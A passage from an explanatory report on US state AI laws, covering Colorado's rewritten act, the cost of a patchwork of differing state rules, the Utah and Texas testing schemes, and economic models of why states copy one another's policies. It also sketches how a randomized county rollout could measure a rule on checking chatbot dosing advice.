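Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree in the 2025 session, and a special session that year only postponed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). After the lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027.

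The new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies must tell people when they use AI in such decisions. Someone who gets a bad result can receive an explanation within 30 days and, in some cases, correct wrong data or ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) notes that companies may get 60 days to fix a violation. Enforcement may also start late, because LawFuel reports that a court order suspending it covers the new law too, until a judge rules on a request that xAI will file after the state finishes its detailed rules.

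Colorado looks like the small state in the example. Fewer than 2% of Americans live there, and technology companies warned that the 2024 act would drive firms away, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. But the act never took effect, so nobody knows how many would have left. Colorado's hospitals, landlords and employers could not have moved easily, although they might have used less AI. The governor's doubts and the federal pressure also make it hard to say how much the companies' warnings mattered.

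The delays also kept Colorado from running the kind of experiment Brandeis's theory envisions. After two years of argument, the state had no evidence on whether a duty of care reduces discrimination.

### How large and costly is the patchwork?

Counts of state AI laws depend on which measures are included. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, counted only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and found 210 in 42 states, of which about 20 became law. The conference's total includes measures on the government's own use of AI, so it greatly overstates what a developer has to follow.

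Cost estimates are also hard to apply to the patchwork. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of developing an affected system. That figure is for a company that starts with no quality controls. California's privacy regulator first estimated that its rules on automated decisions, security audits and privacy risks would cost businesses $3.5 billion in their first year. After narrowing the rules, it reduced the estimate to about $1.2 billion.

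Both figures measure the cost of having rules, not the added cost of rules that differ between states. Suppose obeying one state's law costs a developer $1 million a year. If the other 49 states pass nearly identical laws that cost $50,000 each, the total is $3.45 million. If all 50 laws require completely separate work, the total is $50 million. States can therefore save developers most of the cost of a patchwork by passing similar laws, even without a federal law.

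States can also agree to accept one another's paperwork or the federal government's. California and New York may treat a company as complying with their incident-reporting duty if it obeys an equivalent federal rule. The Illinois bill was stricter because it also required the federal rule to mandate independent audits.

### Testing schemes in Utah and Texas

Utah and Texas have tried something closer to an experiment. In 2024 Utah created an AI office that can agree to reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct violations while the company tests a product. An agreement lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it once.

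One test is close to what went wrong in Alder Creek. In January 2026 Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Doctronic had reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a heart drug, so the reviews should be more informative than that figure.

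Since January 2026, Texas has allowed companies to test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need. They must report every quarter on how well the system works, what they have done about its risks and what users think. A state agency then reports to the legislature each year.

These schemes collect information that ordinary laws do not, but they resemble the race to the bottom, because the state attracts companies by relaxing its rules. The time limits and reports make the exemption easier to defend. The results may still be too favourable, since companies with poor products have little reason to volunteer.

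### Why states may prefer to copy

A state that experiments with a policy bears the cost, while other states can copy a success for much less. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman showed in 1980 that this discourages politicians from trying new policies.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model the problem with two states. An experiment costs *k* and has a probability *p* of producing a policy worth 1. A state on its own should experiment if *p* is greater than *k*. But if its neighbour is already experimenting and the two states want similar policies, a second experiment helps only when the first fails, so its value to the second state falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *p*).

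Suppose an experiment costs 0.3 and has a 50% chance of a success worth 1 to each state. A state on its own would experiment, because the expected benefit of 0.5 is more than the cost. If its neighbour is already experimenting, the state will wait, because a second experiment helps only if the first fails and is therefore worth only 0.25 to it. But both states could use the result, so the second experiment is worth 0.5 to them together, which is more than it costs.

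The model also predicts that states will choose policies their neighbours dislike, to make copying less attractive. State AI laws for the largest developers do not fit that prediction. California worked on the subject for two years, during which a stronger bill was vetoed in 2024 and an expert group wrote a report. New York and Illinois then borrowed much of the result. Copying saved them work and gave developers more uniform rules, but the country tried fewer approaches.

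Callander and Harstad suggest a tournament in which states experiment first and the national government later requires them all to adopt the best policy. States would have a reason to act early and to design rules that others could accept, but some would end up with a policy that suits them badly. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's audit rules before Illinois's audits start in 2028, it would be choosing a national policy before seeing any results.

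Livermore argues in *The Perils of Experimentation* that state experiments produce information about which policies win elections as well as which ones work. Politicians may therefore copy a law from another state because its title is popular, even if it protects no one.

### What would a useful experiment look like?

A state that wants to learn from a rule on dosing tests needs a similar place without the rule for comparison, a way to measure the harm, and enough time. Suppose 100 people a year suffer serious overdoses in a state without the rule, and the rule prevents 20 of the 100 that would otherwise occur in a similar state. Chance alone would typically make the two states' yearly totals differ by about 13, so a gap of 20 might be luck. After four years the gap would be about 80 and the typical chance difference about 27, which would be much stronger evidence.

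Comparing overdoses in a state that has the rule with those in a state that doesn't assumes that hospitals ask patients whether they followed a chatbot's advice, and many do not. It also assumes that the rule affects only one state. If the developer improved the model for everyone, overdoses would fall in both states and the comparison would show no difference, even though the rule had worked. So when a company uses one version nationwide, a state's rule protects more people, but legislators learn less from comparing states.

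Laws on catastrophic risks are even harder to assess, because there will probably be no catastrophes with or without the law. Officials could instead track what auditors find, how quickly companies report incidents and whether they follow their own safety plans. But the same few developers operate in every state, so researchers would mostly have to compare each company's behaviour before and after the law.

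No published study appears to have shown whether a state AI law reduced harm. The best evidence comes from New York City, which since 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. Researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Neither measured whether hiring had become fairer, but both are useful warnings to states that plan to rely on published audits.

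Alder Creek's state could run a better experiment on clinics than on developers. It could require clinics in half its counties, chosen at random, to check their chatbots' dosing advice, and extend the rule to the rest two years later. Clinics serve mostly local patients, so the two groups would stay fairly separate. Patients in the remaining counties would wait longer for protection, which is a serious objection if legislators already know the checks work. If they don't, the delay may be easier to justify than imposing an untested rule on the whole state and never measuring the result.
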